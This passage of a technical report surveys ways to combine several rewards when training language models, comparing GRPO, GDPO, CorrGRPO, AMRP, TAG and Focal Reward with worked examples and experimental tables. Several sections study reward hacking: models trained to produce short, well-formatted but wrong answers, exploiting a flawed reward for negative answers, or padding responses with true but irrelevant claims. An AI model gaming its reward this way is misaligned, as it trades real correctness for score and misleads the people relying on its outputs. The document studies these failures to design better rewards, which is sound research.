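In a test with three objectives, MOPO scored 0.39 for helpfulness, 0.22 for humour and 0.17 for harmlessness, while PARM scored 0.31, 0.17 and 0.23. Training on helpfulness alone gave 0.76, −0.42 and −0.23, so MOPO scored higher on humour and harmlessness but much lower on helpfulness. Agnihotri also set limits on average answer length, and the average stayed within them in every case. He leaves a rigorous theoretical analysis to future work.

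### From the plain average to the worst dimension

A developer who doesn't want to pick a main objective can apply a nonlinear rule to all the averages at once. Xiong and Singh use the generalized mean. (They also call their algorithm MOPO, but it is a different method.) Leaving out the KL penalty, which they subtract from each average, the formula is

$$M_p = \left(\sum_i w_i\,\bar s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}, \qquad \bar s_i = \mathbb{E}[s_i], \qquad p \le 1$$

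The weights add up to one. The formula gives the weighted average when the exponent $p$ is 1, and low scores count for more as $p$ falls. It becomes the harmonic mean when $p$ is −1, and only the lowest average matters as $p$ approaches minus infinity. The table shows three policies for the tides question, with equal weights.

| Exponent $p$ | Always A | Always C | A, B and D equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
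| 1 | 0.733 | 0.700 | 0.733 |
| 0.5 | 0.665 | 0.700 | 0.733 |
| −1 | 0.429 | 0.700 | 0.733 |
| −5 | 0.249 | 0.700 | 0.733 |
| −∞ | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.733 |

Xiong and Singh turn this into a series of weighted sums. They choose a target value for $M_p$ and define the target set as all score averages that reach it. In each round, the algorithm averages the scores of the policies found so far and finds the nearest point in the target set. The direction to that point gives the weights for the next weighted sum, so the scores that fall furthest short usually get the most weight.

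Suppose the target for the tides question is an average of at least 0.73 on every score, with no KL penalty. The first policy always gives A. Its averages are (0.2, 1, 1), and the nearest point in the target set is (0.73, 1, 1), so all the weight goes on factuality. B and D tie under these weights, and we pick B. The averages of A and B together are (0.6, 0.6, 1), so the next step splits the weight equally between factuality and relevance. D is now the best answer. Adding it brings all three averages to 0.733, so an equal mixture of A, B and D meets the target.

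Xiong and Singh prove that the mixture of all the policies found in this way approaches the best achievable distance from the target. Part of the remaining gap shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of rounds, and the rest as the inverse square root of the number of human comparisons. The proof assumes that each reward is a linear function of known features and that the data cover the relevant answers well enough.

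The developer must also choose a sensible target. For the worst-dimension rule with three scores, missing the best achievable value by 0.05 can leave the lowest average up to 0.14 below that value.

The version they tested differs from the one in the proof. It combines policies that were each trained on a single reward, without further training, by averaging their model weights instead of the policies themselves. They ran seven rounds with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and estimated the average scores from 100 training samples.

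With an exponent of 0.5 and rewards for harmlessness and helpfulness, the method came closer to the target than two weighted-sum methods at all five weight settings. At equal weights, its distance from the target was 0.015, against 0.078 and 0.103. With humour in place of helpfulness, it was about level with the better weighted-sum method at three settings and closer to the target at two. The measure favours the new method, because the weighted-sum methods weren't designed to reach that target.

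Xiong and Singh also compared the worst-dimension rule with max-min RLHF, an existing method for raising the lowest reward. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the lowest average reward was 0.034 with the worst-dimension rule and −0.135 with max-min RLHF. For harmlessness and humour, max-min RLHF did better, with 1.146 against 1.097.

### The worst average and the worst answer

Maximizing the lowest average is less cautious than it sounds. The equal mixture of A, B and D scores 0.733 and always giving C scores 0.7, so the rule selects the mixture, although every answer in it has a serious fault. No other policy does as well as the mixture, because each answer's scores add up to at most 2.2.

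The KL penalty only partly restores C's probability. With $\beta = 0.1$ and equal starting probabilities, the best policy under this rule gives A, B and D 27% each and C 19%. The equal-weight sum gives the same policy, because the three scores play symmetrical roles in this example and the weights that balance the averages are therefore equal. Taking the minimum of each answer's own scores instead gave C 98%.

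A requirement on the average answer is reasonable when the total matters, such as the number of wrong answers a company has to correct, but not for a reader who asks one question about the tides. Some requirements only make sense as averages. A developer can ask that a model refuse no more than 2% of harmless questions, but can't apply that limit to a single answer.

An average can also hide differences between topics. Suppose 80% of questions are about well-known subjects, where factuality is 0.99, and 20% are medical, where it is 0.55. The overall average is 0.902, which meets a floor of 0.9. A separate floor for medical questions, with its own multiplier, would solve this as long as each batch contains enough medical questions to estimate their average factuality.

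### Limiting the share of bad answers

Defenders of average requirements can reply that the problem lies in what the developer averages. Instead of average factuality, the developer can limit the share of answers that fall below a threshold:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\mathbb{1}[s_F < \tau]\,\bigr] \le \delta$$

If the requirement limits the share of failing answers, very good answers can no longer make up for very bad ones, because each answer either passes or fails. In the Lagrangian, this limit becomes a penalty of $\lambda$ for every failing answer, and training adjusts $\lambda$ until the share of failures is small enough.

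For the tides question, suppose an answer fails if any of its scores is below 0.5, and at most 1% of answers may fail. If the main objective is the equal-weight average and $\beta = 0.1$, a penalty of about 0.60 is enough to give C 99% of the probability. This comes close to a veto, but the developer chooses an acceptable failure rate instead of guessing the size of the penalty. If the acceptable failure rate were zero, this would be the requirement on single answers that Dai and colleagues started from.

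*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors to Safe RLHF that replace the average in other ways. HC-RLHF requires a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

Low failure rates are hard to measure. If 1% of answers fail, a sample of 1,000 contains ten failures on average, with a standard deviation of about three. Errors by the checker are a bigger problem. If it wrongly fails 3% of good answers whatever the model writes, the measured rate can't fall to 1%, and the multiplier keeps rising even after the model stops making real mistakes.

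## How the training algorithm changes the combination

A Lagrange multiplier changes a score's weight to meet a target the developer has set. GRPO also changes how much each score matters, but as a side effect of how it calculates advantages. The reward the model learns from can therefore differ a good deal from the rule the developer wrote.

### Dividing by the spread of the group

For a prompt with $G$ sampled answers, GRPO converts the combined reward $r_j$ of answer $j$ into the advantage

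$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the reward's scale. Doubling every weight therefore has no effect, because the standard deviation doubles too and the KL penalty is a separate term that stays the same. In the formula for the best policy, doubling every weight had the same effect as halving $\beta$.

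Dividing by the standard deviation can also turn a small difference into a large one. For the tides question, the equal-weight sum gives C a reward only 0.033 lower than the other answers, but the standard deviation is 0.0144, so the division multiplies this gap by 69. C's advantage is −1.73, and it would have been the same if C had been nonsense with a reward of 0.1.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show the problem with two answers and two yes/no requirements. Suppose the first answer meets neither requirement. If the second meets one, the totals are (0, 1), and if it meets both, they are (0, 2). GRPO gives the answers advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases, although the second answer satisfies two requirements in one case and only one in the other. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of answers. Dividing by the number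 of answers would give −1 and +1.)

One remedy is to leave out the division, as the Dr. GRPO variant does. The advantages are then −0.5 and +0.5 in the first case and −1 and +1 in the second. When Liu and colleagues tested this with separate scores for correct content and correct format, the model never learned the format.

### GDPO: standardizing each score first

Liu and colleagues instead standardize each score separately within the group and add the results afterwards. They call the method Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO). With weights $w_k$, its formula is

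$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{s_k(y_j) - \mathrm{mean}_k}{\mathrm{std}_k}$$

where the mean and standard deviation of score $k$ cover the answers to one prompt. A score that is the same for every answer contributes zero. With totals of (0, 1), only one requirement separates the answers, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. With totals of (0, 2), both do, and the advantages double to −1.41 and +1.41. A final step standardizes the sums across the whole batch (all the prompts in one update), so that adding more scores doesn't make the updates larger.

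With equal weights, GDPO can't separate three answers that each meet exactly one of two requirements, although Liu and colleagues claim it can. Each answer's second score is one minus its first, so the two standardized scores cancel. GDPO can separate some ties when there are more scores. Suppose two of four answers meet only the first requirement, one meets only the second, and one meets only the third. GRPO gives all four an advantage of zero. GDPO gives the first two −0.13 and the other two +0.13, because it gives more credit for a requirement that fewer answers met.

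In the first experiment, small Qwen2.5 models learned to call external software. Their outputs received a format score of 0 or 1 and a correctness score from −3 to 3. Averaged over five training runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it used the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. For the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's advantage was 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in correct format. The correctness score's wider range gave it more influence in the plain sum, so part of GDPO's advantage may come simply from putting the two scores on the same scale.

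A difference in units can't explain the results in mathematics, because both scores were 0 or 1, one for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, as percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Too long, untrained | Too long, GRPO | Too long, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
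| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 | 71.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures for all three models, though none regained its original accuracy on AIME. On easier benchmarks, GRPO sometimes had slightly higher accuracy. With three scores for programming (tests passed, length and not crashing), the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO produced fewer crashes and overlong answers.

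### When a score hardly varies

Within a single group, GDPO is still a weighted sum, but the effective weight of score $k$ is $w_k/\mathrm{std}_k$. The scores' units therefore no longer affect the result, but the relative weights of the scores now differ from prompt to prompt, and a score that hardly varies within a group gets a very large effective weight.

Suppose four answers to another question differ widely in factuality but barely in relevance. The table shows their advantages with equal weights, before GDPO's final step.

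| Answer | Factuality | Relevance | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | +1.38 | +0.41 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.97 | +0.04 | +1.00 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.97 | +0.04 | +1.00 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.95 | −1.45 | −2.41 |

GDPO ranks two half-true answers above the most factual one because of a 0.02 difference in relevance, which is probably smaller than the grader's error. The same difference would hardly affect a plain sum.

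The effect is milder for yes/no scores. In a group of eight, passing and failing answers are 2 standard deviations apart when four answers meet a requirement, and 3 apart when only one fails it. An answer can therefore lose 1.5 times as much for a formatting mistake that no other answer makes as for failing a requirement that half the group fails.

In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) applied GDPO to continuous scores for image captions. Their scores resemble the three in this report's example: the share of a caption's claims that are correct and useful, the share of a reference caption that it covers, and the quality of its language. They prove that GRPO on a sum treats all answers with the same total alike, whatever their individual scores, but a developer who chooses a sum is asking for this. Within any one group, GDPO also treats answers alike if their totals match under its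 adjusted weights. Ye and colleagues report better captions with GDPO than with GRPO. Their complete method, which also withholds the language score from captions that are too long or too short, raised a 3-billion-parameter model from 43.3 to 50.8 on a benchmark for correctness and completeness.

### Weights that follow the learning stage

Nearly constant scores become a bigger problem during training, as the model learns to do well on some scores before others. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports this in the same kind of tool-calling task. Under GRPO, the correctness score rose quickly and levelled off after about 25 to 30 steps, while the format score stayed near zero for much of that time. Once a score has levelled off, most of its remaining variation is noise. GDPO then scales this noise up to the same size as the useful differences in the other scores.

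Their remedy, stage-aware weighting, gives each score a weight proportional to its coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. He and colleagues calculate this across the batch at every step:

$$w_k = \frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_l \mathrm{CV}_l}, \qquad \mathrm{CV}_k = \frac{\mathrm{std}_k}{\mathrm{mean}_k}$$

If the whole batch looked like the four answers in the last table, the coefficient would be 0.57 for factuality and 0.01 for relevance. Factuality would then get about 54 times the weight of relevance, and GDPO would again rank answer 1 first.

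The gains were small. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, stage-aware weighting raised overall tool-calling accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% with GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% with GDPO. For the 3-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy from 36.3% to 36.4% with GRPO and from 35.6% to 36.6% with GDPO. These figures are averages over four evaluation runs, so variation between training runs could account for differences of this size.

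The coefficient of variation is also an imperfect guide to what a model can still learn. For a yes/no score, it is 0.1 when 99% of answers pass, 1 when half pass and about 10 when only 1% pass. A requirement that the model almost never meets therefore gets most of the weight, even if the few passes are grading errors.

### CorrGRPO: adjusting for correlated scores

GRPO's standard deviation also depends on whether the scores rise and fall together. If $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of score $k$, and $\rho_{kl}$ is the correlation between scores $k$ and $l$, the variance of their sum is

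$$\mathrm{Var}\Bigl(\sum_k s_k\Bigr) = \sum_k\sum_l \sigma_k\,\sigma_l\,\rho_{kl}$$

Positive correlations between scores make the total vary more, which shrinks the advantages, while negative correlations enlarge them. In the tides example, each pair of scores has a correlation of about −0.5. An answer that does badly on one score tends to do well on another, so the totals nearly tie, and dividing by their small spread magnifies the remaining gap.

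Hu, Jing and colleagues (*CorrGRPO*, 2026) object that scores with large standard deviations dominate this calculation. In their example with three scores, one has such a wide range that its variance accounts for 91% of the total, while a correlation of 0.98 between the other two hardly affects the result. They keep the combined reward in the numerator but divide by $\sqrt{\sum_k\sum_l \rho_{kl}}$, which contains only correlations. If we add up the scores in the tides example without weights, C's advantage becomes −0.57, compared with −1.73 in GRPO and −0.23 in GDPO before its final step.

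CorrGRPO multiplies all the advantages in a group by the same positive number, so it changes how much each prompt contributes to the update but not which answers training favours for that prompt. Even so, its reported gains are larger than those of stage-aware weighting. Hu and colleagues trained programming models on seven scores, including whether the code ran, whether it passed all tests and how fast it was. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt, averaged over four benchmarks.

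| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.0 | 26.0 | 28.1 |
| 1.5B | 35.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| 3B | 43.3 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
| 7B | 47.3 | 48.9 | 51.5 |

CorrGRPO also improved tool calling for all three models tested. In a test of agents that had to complete tasks while ignoring malicious instructions, it raised a combined score for usefulness and security from 60.1% to 89.6% for one model but lowered it from 80.3% to 79.6% for another.

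It is hard to tell how much of CorrGRPO's benefit comes from the correlations. The seven weighted programming scores add up to at most 1.5, so the standard deviation of their total, which plain GRPO divides by, is well below 1. CorrGRPO's denominator is at least 1 whenever some score varies and no correlation is negative, so its advantages are usually smaller than plain GRPO's. Smaller advantages give any KL penalty more influence. Hu and colleagues also found that their models often kept more variety in their answers during training, which the researchers think helped performance. Plain GRPO with smaller advantages might have had some of the same benefit.

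### Easy scores that crowd out hard ones

In the mathematics experiment, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned within about 100 training steps to keep its answers short, but its accuracy fell at the same time, under both GDPO and GRPO. Halving the weight on length barely changed how often a larger model exceeded the limit. Only a weight of 0.25, with correctness weighted at 1, clearly relaxed the constraint on AIME.

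In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems with equal weights for accuracy, format and length. Under this weighting, a correct answer in the wrong format can get the same total as a wrong answer in the right format. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total rose from 1.45 to 1.97 out of 3 while accuracy fell from 0.26 to 0.09, and soon most answers were short and correctly formatted but wrong.

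The weighted sum still gave a correct, tidy and short answer a higher reward than a wrong one. But once nearly every sampled answer was wrong, few groups contained a correct one for GRPO to reinforce, so the model was stuck with a policy that did not even maximise that reward.

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training. Each score gets a priority equal to the product of three factors:

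$$U_k = \underbrace{\mathrm{sp}\bigl(5(\bar\mu - \mu_k)\bigr)}_{\text{shortfall}} \cdot \underbrace{\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}\right)}_{\text{variability}} \cdot \underbrace{\mathrm{sp}(-5\Delta_k)}_{\text{lack of progress}}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are running estimates of the score's mean and standard deviation, $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means, $\Delta_k$ is the latest change in the mean, and $\mathrm{sp}(z) = \log(1+e^z)$. The weights are proportional to the priorities. Suppose all three scores are yes/no checks, accuracy averages 0.25, format and length each average 0.95, and none of these averages has changed recently. Accuracy then gets a weight of 2.73 and the others 0.14 each. A wrong answer that passes the format and length checks earns 0.27, compared with 2.73 for a correct answer that fails both.

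AMRP was tested with three training algorithms. The table shows average scores over three mathematics benchmarks. The untrained model averaged 55.9 for accuracy and 25.6 for format.

| Algorithm | Accuracy, fixed weights | Accuracy, AMRP | Format, fixed weights | Format, AMRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.5 | 60.7 | 94.4 | 70.2 |
| GDPO | 52.5 | 57.2 | 86.2 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 54.3 | 57.8 | 53.5 | 49.3 |

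With the same fixed weights, accuracy was 15 to 17 points lower under GRPO than under the other two algorithms, which is strong evidence that the algorithm affects what a model learns from a weighted sum. AMRP raised accuracy in every case but lowered the format score. With GRPO, the equal-weight average of accuracy, format and length fell from 75.4 to 66.8, so AMRP is an improvement only for a developer who values accuracy more than the other two scores. Giving accuracy a fixed weight twice that of the other scores raised accuracy only to 45.9.

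They also trained models to write long answers with citations, scoring correctness and citation quality. Across two benchmarks, AMRP raised average correctness from 38.4 to 43.7 for the Qwen model and from 37.4 to 65.7 for a Llama model, and citation quality improved for both. Most of the Llama gain came from one benchmark, ELI5, where correctness rose from 14.8 to 65.3. A rise that large on an automatic measure needs checking by human readers. On general chat prompts, where helpfulness, correctness and coherence tended to improve together, the overall gain was only about half a point.

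### How an easy score can win outright

Training in that experiment could get stuck on wrong answers even though better ones were possible, but sometimes the combination rule itself favours the easy score. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyses this with a model of training that has a primary score, such as correctness, and an auxiliary one, such as brevity, each 0 or 1. The model compares two strategies. The easy strategy always earns the auxiliary score, and also earns the primary score with probability $\eta$. The hard strategy tries to earn the primary score. It earns both scores with probability $\eta$; otherwise, it earns the primary score alone with probability $\rho$ and nothing with probability $1-\rho$.

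Let $f$ be any rule that treats the two scores alike, so that $f(1,0) = f(0,1)$. The easy strategy's average reward then exceeds the hard one's by

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\bigl(f(1,0) - f(0,0)\bigr)$$

This is positive whenever the hard strategy can fail and the rule gives credit for one score alone. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the equal-weight average of the two scores is 0.55 for the easy strategy and 0.505 for the hard one. Li and colleagues prove that an idealized version of GRPO, without sampling noise, ends up always using the easy strategy, even if the model starts by preferring the hard one.

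A Pareto-optimal strategy can still serve the real goal poorly. Pareto-optimality on the measured scores means that neither score can be improved without lowering the other, but it doesn't determine which score to favor. The easy strategy averages 0.1 on the primary score and 1 on the auxiliary score, while the hard strategy averages 0.91 and 0.1. Each is better on one score, so both are Pareto-optimal. But if the user mostly wants correct answers, say with true weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the easy strategy is worth only 0.19 and the hard one 0.83.

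Raising the primary weight helps in this model if the ratio of the weights exceeds $1/\rho$. With $\rho = 0.9$, a ratio of 1.12 is enough, but on a harder prompt with $\rho = 0.05$, the ratio must exceed 20. GRPO adds another problem on hard prompts. Suppose none of eight answers is correct, two are brief, and brevity has a weight of 0.1. The two brief answers get a reward of 0.1 and the rest get 0, which GRPO converts to advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. A weight of 0.001 would produce the same advantages. Even a weight on correctness large enough to act as a veto can't prevent this, because correctness is the same for all eight answers.

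This may help explain why reducing the length weight had so little effect under GRPO in the earlier experiment. It can't be the whole explanation, because reducing the weight had almost as little effect under GDPO, which preserves the weight in such groups by multiplying each standardized score by its weight.

### Giving auxiliary credit only for correct answers

Li and colleagues propose Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), which chooses one score as the anchor, $s_a$, and multiplies it by a bonus for the others:

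$$r = s_a\,\frac{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k s_k}{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k}$$

With one auxiliary score and $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct but long answer earns 0.5, and a correct and brief answer earns 1.

The method chooses the anchor by training the model briefly on each score alone and measuring how far the model moves from its starting point, in KL divergence per token. It picks the score that moves the model least, on the reasoning that an easily exploited score pulls the model towards strange new behaviour. In the mathematics and programming tests, training on the auxiliary score moved the model 2.8 to 23 times as far as training on correctness, so the method always chose correctness.

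They then trained Qwen3 models on mathematics with two auxiliary scores. One rewarded answers of fewer than 200 tokens. The other was deliberately flawed and rewarded any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. The table shows the share of problems the models solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Training reward | Brevity, 4B | Length in tokens | Negative answers, 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B |
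|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 0.481 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 0.026 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 0.040 |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 | 0.387 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| Separately standardized scores | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 | 0.033 |
| TAG | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 0.494 |

Training on the equal-weight sum produced nine-token guesses in one case and almost only negative answers in the other. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation didn't help, which fits the analysis, because the sum itself favours the easy strategy. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 worked for the larger model in the case with negative answers but failed in the other cases. TAG shortened answers by 44% compared with training on correctness alone, but accuracy fell by about five percentage points. In programming, where the auxiliary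 score rewarded fast programs, TAG preserved accuracy.

The method needs one score that matters more than the rest. In mathematics, correctness is an obvious choice, but an answer to an open question must also be relevant and complete. If factuality were the anchor for the tides question and both $\lambda$s were 1, B and D would each earn 0.733, C would earn 0.56 and A only 0.2. These rewards would suit the editor better than the student. The automatic choice of anchor might not select factuality, since training on precision alone can move a model a long way, towards answers with almost no claims. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small movement doesn't guarantee that a score matches the real goal.

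### Focal Reward: weight for criteria with room to improve

A rubric with many criteria often has no obvious anchor. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, shift weight towards criteria that even the better answers in a group don't yet satisfy. A judge model first compares the answers in pairs and scores them on every criterion. The usual fixed weights turn these scores into wins and losses, which give each answer a provisional reward. Huang and colleagues then calculate the average score on each criterion, counting answers with higher provisional rewards more heavily, and divide it by the maximum possible score. The result, $P_k$, measures how nearly the criterion is satisfied. The new weight is proportional to

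$$w_k\,(1 - P_k + \epsilon)^{\gamma}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant and they set $\gamma = 2$. If fluency has a $P_k$ of 0.9 and a specific request from the user has one of 0.4, the factors are about 0.01 and 0.36. The request then counts 36 times as much as fluency, assuming equal original weights. The judge doesn't have to score anything again, so the extra cost is negligible.

Huang and colleagues compared the method with several fixed rules on six benchmarks for general quality, writing, science and health. The table shows the average scores.

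| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 33.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| Veto | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
| Minimum score | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Equal weights | 43.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| Focal Reward from equal weights | 45.7 | 60.0 | 67.9 |

A second version, which started from weights chosen by GPT-4o, performed about as well. Focal Reward beat the better of the two fixed weightings in 35 of 36 comparisons across both versions, all models and all benchmarks. Ordinary weighted sums also beat the veto and the minimum on average. In mathematics, however, TAG's gate did far better than the equal-weight sum. Gates seem to suit tasks with one reliable check better than rubrics with many uncertain checks, as the experiments with GEAR and CARE also suggested.

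Focal Reward, AMRP and stage-aware weighting all vary how much a gain on one criterion can offset a loss on another, so the same two answers can rank differently early and late in training, or even in two groups sampled from the same policy. Unlike Lagrange multiplier methods, they set no target score at which a criterion counts as satisfied. If a criterion is impossible to meet, or the judge keeps misinterpreting it, its score stays low and its weight stays high.

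### What changes with a product or a gate

GRPO normalizes a nonlinear reward just as it does a weighted sum. For the tides question, the product and the minimum both give C the highest reward and the other three answers equal rewards. In the exact solution with $\beta = 0.1$, C had a probability of 58% under the product and 98% under the minimum, but in GRPO both rules give C an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. As long as these are the only four answers the model can give, the two rules have the same effect in GRPO.

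In a product, each score's influence depends on its proportional variation rather than its absolute variation. In the earlier group of four answers, factuality varied ninefold, from 0.1 to 0.9, while relevance varied by about 2%, so the product ranks the answers almost entirely by factuality. This is reasonable if the small differences in relevance are noise, but a developer can't correct it by putting weights in front of the scores. The weights would multiply every product by the same constant, which leaves the ranking unchanged, and the normalization cancels the effect on the size of the reward. Raising a score to a power does change its influence.

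A product or gate also withholds credit from an answer that earns only the easy score, which a weighted sum can't do. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving the length reward only to correct answers. Under GDPO, this change raised the larger DeepSeek model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% it had before training, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. Under GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% and the share of overlong answers from 2.1% to 29.2%. With this condition, lowering the weight on length steadily relaxed the limit. The gate still produces no signal when every answer in a group is wrong.

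Withholding this credit isn't always enough, as the minimum's failure in Li and colleagues' experiment shows. With yes/no scores, the minimum and the product are the same rule. Both give nothing to a correct answer of 300 tokens, so the model could earn a reward only by being both correct and brief, and nine-token guesses were an easy way to do that occasionally. TAG is also a product, but it avoids this problem by rescaling brevity to run from 0.5 to 1, so a correct answer gets at least half the reward whatever its length.

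A developer who wants to use a product of scores with GDPO can't simply multiply the standardized scores, because they are negative for below-average answers. The developer could instead standardize the logarithms of the scores and add them, but a score that hardly varies would then have the same exaggerated influence as in ordinary GDPO.

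## Rewards for long answers that are both true and relevant

The most detailed published reward for long factual answers is mainly a sum, although products and gates can withhold credit from true but irrelevant text. Chen and colleagues designed the reward to discourage accurate but irrelevant answers, like the one about Leon Wildes, without making the model so cautious that it said almost nothing.

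### A weighted sum behind a format gate

For an answer $y$ with $T$ claims, $S$ of them supported, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the answer is malformed} \\[4pt] \dfrac{S}{T+1} + w_D \log(1+S) + w_R\,\mathbb{1}[\,y \text{ beats } y_{\mathrm{ref}}\,] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model has to write out its reasoning before its answer and enclose each in its own markers. An answer that breaks this format gets −1, while any other answer gets at least 0, so the first line acts as a veto. The second line is a weighted sum, with weights of 1 on factuality, $w_D$ on detail and $w_R$ on relevance.

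The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator. Chen and colleagues added the 1 to avoid dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims, but it also lowers the reward for very short answers. One correct claim earns 0.5, and fifty correct claims earn 0.98. The table uses the earlier example of a model that can state up to five claims, with chances of being right of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5.

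| Claims stated | Expected precision | Expected value of $S/(T+1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.925 | 0.617 |
| 3 | 0.883 | 0.663 |
| 4 | 0.813 | 0.650 |
| 5 | 0.750 | 0.625 |

The adjusted version is highest at three claims instead of one. In general, adding a claim raises the expected value of the first term only if the claim's chance of being supported exceeds the term's current value.

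The second term rewards detail, and the logarithm makes the first few supported claims worth the most. With a detail weight of 0.1, going from no supported claims to ten adds 0.24 to the reward, but going from 40 to 50 adds only 0.02. In the five-claim example, this weight makes the fourth claim worth stating but not the fifth.

The third term uses the untrained model as a judge. The judge writes its own answer to the question and compares it with the answer from the model being trained. The judge's instructions are to ignore length and not to check facts. The trained model's answer earns the same reward whether it wins narrowly or clearly, so this term is a step function. It measures general quality as well as relevance.

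Chen and colleagues trained with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the weights have the same effect for every prompt. With a relevance weight of 0.1, winning the comparison always adds as much to the reward as a rise of 0.1 in the first term.

### Results after full training

Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,000 synthetic questions, using the most precise of ten sampled answers to each. They then ran reinforcement learning on about 4,000 more questions, with four answers per question. Checking the claims required 32 high-end GPUs, the same number as updating the model.

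They tested the trained model on six sets of open-ended factual questions. VeriScore counted the claims, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the untrained model's. The table also includes direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from stored pairs of answers instead of answers generated during training.

| Model | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
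| Fine-tuned | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuned, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Reinforcement learning with the new reward reduced the share of unsupported claims by 23.1 percentage points and increased the number of supported claims by 23%. Average helpfulness didn't fall, although on one set of especially hard prompts the trained model won only 47.1% of comparisons.

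Selecting answers for precision alone can shorten them. In the fine-tuning stage, picking the most precise of ten answers raised precision by 10.9 points but cut the number of supported claims by a quarter. For DPO, Chen and colleagues prevented this loss by pairing a more precise answer with a less precise one of similar length. The DPO model was almost as precise as the final model, but GPT-4o usually preferred the untrained model's answers to those of the DPO model.

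They also varied the weights. All the trained models in this table used reinforcement learning after the same fine-tuning.

| Detail weight | Relevance weight | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
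| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training with the factuality term alone increased the number of supported claims in answers. The 1 in the denominator may be part of the reason. But the win rate fell below 50%, and adding a small detail weight lowered it further. That weight also raised precision by 4.8 points, which is surprising because the detail term does not count errors. Chen and colleagues read the answers and found more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Such statements are easy to get right, so they raise both precision and the claim count.

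The relevance term had smaller drawbacks. Adding it to the factuality term raised the win rate by 10.9 points, but lowered precision by 1.6 points and removed one supported claim per answer. The main results use this version, which has no detail term. Raising the detail weight to 0.1 brought the padding back.

### When padding pays

Suppose an answer has 12 claims, 10 of them supported, and the model adds 10 true but irrelevant claims. The first term rises from 10/13, or 0.769, to 20/23, or 0.870. With a detail weight of 0.1, the second term rises by 0.065, so the total gain is about 0.165.

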